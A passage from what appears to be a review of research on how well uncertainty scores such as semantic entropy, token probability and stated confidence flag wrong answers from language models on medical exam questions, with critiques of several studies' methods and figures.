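Letter probability worked less well on an exam from mainland China, where its AUROC was 0.56 for Phi-3 Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Bentegeac and colleagues suspect that these small models were trained on little Chinese text. They did not test semantic entropy or any other method that compares samples, so their results don't show how letter probability performs relative to those methods.

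### How little stated confidence varies

Stated confidence can be uninformative even when models rate every option. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) had 12 models divide 100% among the four options of each question. They used 1,965 questions, made up of 655 licensing-exam questions and two rewordings of each. The models' confidence averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong.

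Omar and colleagues don't report AUROC, but their means and standard deviations allow a rough estimate if the confidences follow a normal distribution. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 64% when it was right and 59% when it was wrong, each with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, which gives an AUROC of about 0.60. Qwen2-7B's average confidence was slightly higher when it was wrong, which gives an AUROC of about 0.47.

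The prompt affected calibration. GPT-4o was underconfident, averaging 63% confidence while answering 74% of the questions correctly. But in Bentegeac and colleagues' tests, where it gave a single number, its typical confidence was at least 90%.

Omar and colleagues emphasise that less accurate models tended to be more confident, but this correlation of −0.40 across models doesn't measure how well a single model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

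*Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study of the Chinese nursing licence exam, supports the same conclusion. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, answered 237 questions and gave a confidence of 8 or more to between 88% and 94% of their wrong answers. They gave such ratings to their right answers only slightly more often. Using only whether a rating was 8 or more to distinguish right answers from wrong ones would give an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.54.

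*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* tests newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 2,000 MedMCQA questions. It also measures only stated confidence, so it can't show whether another score would do better for these models.

### Written answers in women's health

Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy*, rewrote more than 1,600 questions from British specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology as short-answer questions, without the answer options. The questions came from a private database, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have seen them in training. GPT-4o answered each question ten times at temperature 1, and a language model compared its answers with the reference answer.

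| Questions | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Perplexity, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Part One of the exam, mostly factual | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Part Two, mostly clinical reasoning | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Answers under 15 characters | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Answers over 60 characters | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The version of semantic entropy that only counts samples scored 0.75 overall, so users without access to token probabilities would lose very little. Semantic entropy's lead over perplexity is well outside the margins of error except for the shortest answers, where the data contain so few mistakes that the 95% range for semantic entropy runs from 0.74 to 1.00.

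Penny-Dimri and colleagues tested the two scores slightly differently. For perplexity, they graded the answer with the lowest perplexity among the ten. For semantic entropy, they graded the lowest-perplexity answer in the largest group of answers with the same meaning, and counted the question as wrong if two groups tied for largest. Ties happen when the answers disagree, which is also when entropy is high. If all ten answers differ in meaning, the question has the highest possible entropy and is automatically counted as wrong. This favours semantic entropy, though the effect may be small because accuracy was about 50% under both procedures.

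They also tested perplexity but not sequence likelihood, which did better than perplexity in Aichberger and colleagues' question-answering tests. Part of the 0.14 gap may come from perplexity's averaging over tokens.

Three specialists marked the answers to 105 randomly chosen questions. Measured against their marks, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose to 0.97. The table shows the share of answers marked correct for questions with one, two or five meaning groups.

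| Meaning groups | Lowest perplexity, clinicians | Lowest perplexity, model | Largest group, clinicians | Largest group, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 86% | 90% | 86% |
| 2 | 37% | 42% | 11% | 32% |
| 5 | 11% | 0% | 5% | 11% |

In the first row, where all ten answers are in one group, the lowest-perplexity answer overall is also the lowest-perplexity answer in the largest group, so both should get the same marks. The model's marks are the same, but the clinicians' marks are 57% and 90%. The clinicians seem to have judged something different the second time, perhaps the group as a whole. The 0.97 therefore isn't comparable with the 0.76 from automatic marking, and it probably overstates how well semantic entropy identifies a single wrong answer.

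### Ten models and three kinds of score

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) compared likelihood, stated confidence and semantic entropy on ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 specialties. The models chose an option and wrote a short answer, and the researchers scored the option against the answer key. For stated confidence, the model rated its answer in a second call.

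Semantic entropy, computed from the options chosen in ten samples, performed best overall in both ranking and calibration. Greedy likelihood performed poorly on most models, though it had done well on general questions. The next table gives results for the two reasoning models on the six more common specialties.

| Score | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1 70B | AUROC, s1.1 32B | ECE, DeepSeek-R1 70B | ECE, s1.1 32B |
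|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy likelihood | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Average token probability | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Signs of hesitation in the reasoning | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The hesitation score is a regression on the length of the reasoning, the number of questions in it and the number of times "Wait" appears. It needs only one response, but Testoni and Calixto fitted it on marked answers to 40% of the questions. Its low ECE therefore can't be fairly compared with those of the other scores, which they left unadjusted.

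Likelihood was also at a disadvantage because it covered the whole written answer, while semantic entropy used only the chosen option. Bentegeac and colleagues instead used the probability of the option letter alone, which had an AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.87 for semantic entropy in one of Testoni and Calixto's tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the values were 0.73 and 0.81. The two studies used different sets of MedQA questions, so these gaps are only a rough guide to how much semantic entropy gains from its ten samples.

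Testoni and Calixto shuffled the answer options for every sample, which may account for some of what the samples add. A model that tends to choose the first option will then choose different answers across samples, which raises its entropy. The probability of one letter under a single order can't reveal this tendency.

The smallest of the ten models, Llama 3.2 3B, had the best AUROC in the main tests despite its low accuracy. Biomedical training gave no clear advantage. In the tests at temperature 1, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained further on medical text had an AUROC of 0.86 and an ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.87 and 0.04 for the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B.

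Testoni and Calixto stress that the quality of the scores varies by specialty, but the evidence for this is weak for the closed models they tested. The AUROC of semantic entropy on GPT-4.1 was 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology. Each specialty had 145 questions and only about 15 wrong answers, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Every model got between 27% and 35% of the speech-language pathology questions right, including models that scored above 85% elsewhere, so the answer key may contain errors. GPT-4.1's reported results for this specialty are also inconsistent. An accuracy of 31% and an AUROC of 0.50 imply that its Brier score is at least about 0.11 and that the average of its Brier score and ECE is at least 0.05, but the reported average is 0.016.

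### Why medical questions could change the order

Semantic entropy depends on software that can recognise when two answers mean the same thing, and medical terms make that harder. "Hyponatraemia" and "hypernatraemia" differ by only a few letters, but the first means too little sodium in the blood and the second too much. When experts checked how the software had grouped answers by meaning in Penny-Dimri and colleagues' study, the grouping was fully correct for only 30% of the questions. Semantic entropy still ranked answers fairly well, probably because even a flawed grouping tends to produce more groups when the answers vary more. Testoni and Calixto used multiple-choice tests, which avoid the grouping problem, so their results don't establish how well semantic entropy works on free text.

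Questions with several acceptable answers cause a different error. When a model's samples split between two antibiotics, the entropy rises even though either drug is suitable. If the benchmark has only one reference answer, the other drug is also marked wrong.

Penny-Dimri and colleagues' questions are open to this error because the original exams asked for the best of several listed options, and without the list, other answers may be acceptable. When the samples formed three or more groups, the clinicians accepted more of the lowest-perplexity answers than the automatic marker did. Strict marking may therefore have made high entropy look like a better sign of error than it was.

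A model can also repeat the same medical mistake in every sample. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured the confidence of several models, including the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, using entropy and agreement between samples. Even the best models had low accuracy and were overconfident, which means their samples often agreed on wrong answers.

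*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) examines uncertainty caused by unclear medical questions. Semantic entropy had AUROCs only slightly above 0.5, while a trained estimator was nearly perfect. A score that helps find wrong answers may therefore be a poor guide to when a model should ask the patient for more information.

These problems make it risky to treat semantic entropy as the standard choice for medicine. *Calibrated?* (2026) adopts it as the most consistently calibrated method for clinical questions, citing Penny-Dimri and colleagues and Testoni and Calixto. But Penny-Dimri and colleagues use "calibration" to describe AUROC results, and AUROC doesn't measure calibration. *Calibrated?* also defines confidence as one minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum. If the samples are spread evenly over four options, this confidence is zero, even though a random guess would be right 25% of the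 time.

### From exam questions to patients

All the results above come from questions with known answers. Discussing a study by Savage and colleagues, *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (2024) points out that question answering differs from work with real health records. According to Testoni and Calixto, that study found that agreement between samples worked best on diagnosis and treatment questions. Testoni and Calixto also describe *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025), which argues that token probabilities are poorly suited to diagnosis.

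Clinical documents may need entirely different methods. *Reverse Probing* (2026) adapts eight general scores to existing clinical summaries, which have no alternative samples to compare. For semantic entropy, a model explains each sentence ten times, and the score measures how much the explanations differ. This shows how consistently the model interprets the sentence rather than how likely the sentence is to be wrong.

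A threshold chosen on exam questions may also give false reassurance on harder cases. Of GPT-4o's exam answers above the threshold, 98% were right. If its accuracy fell to 60% on real cases, and the threshold still passed 79% of right answers and 13% of wrong ones, only 90% of the answers above the threshold would be right. The error rate among answers a doctor trusted would rise from 2% to 10%.

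None of these comparisons measured what happens when clinicians see an uncertainty score. Bentegeac and colleagues left that to future work, and Testoni and Calixto did not study how to present uncertainty to users. A score with a high AUROC could still do harm if clinicians stopped checking the answers rated as safe.

The comparisons are also all medical, so they don't show how the methods would rank in law or finance. Legal questions, like treatment questions, often have several defensible answers, but it would take a direct test to tell whether this weakens semantic entropy in the same way.
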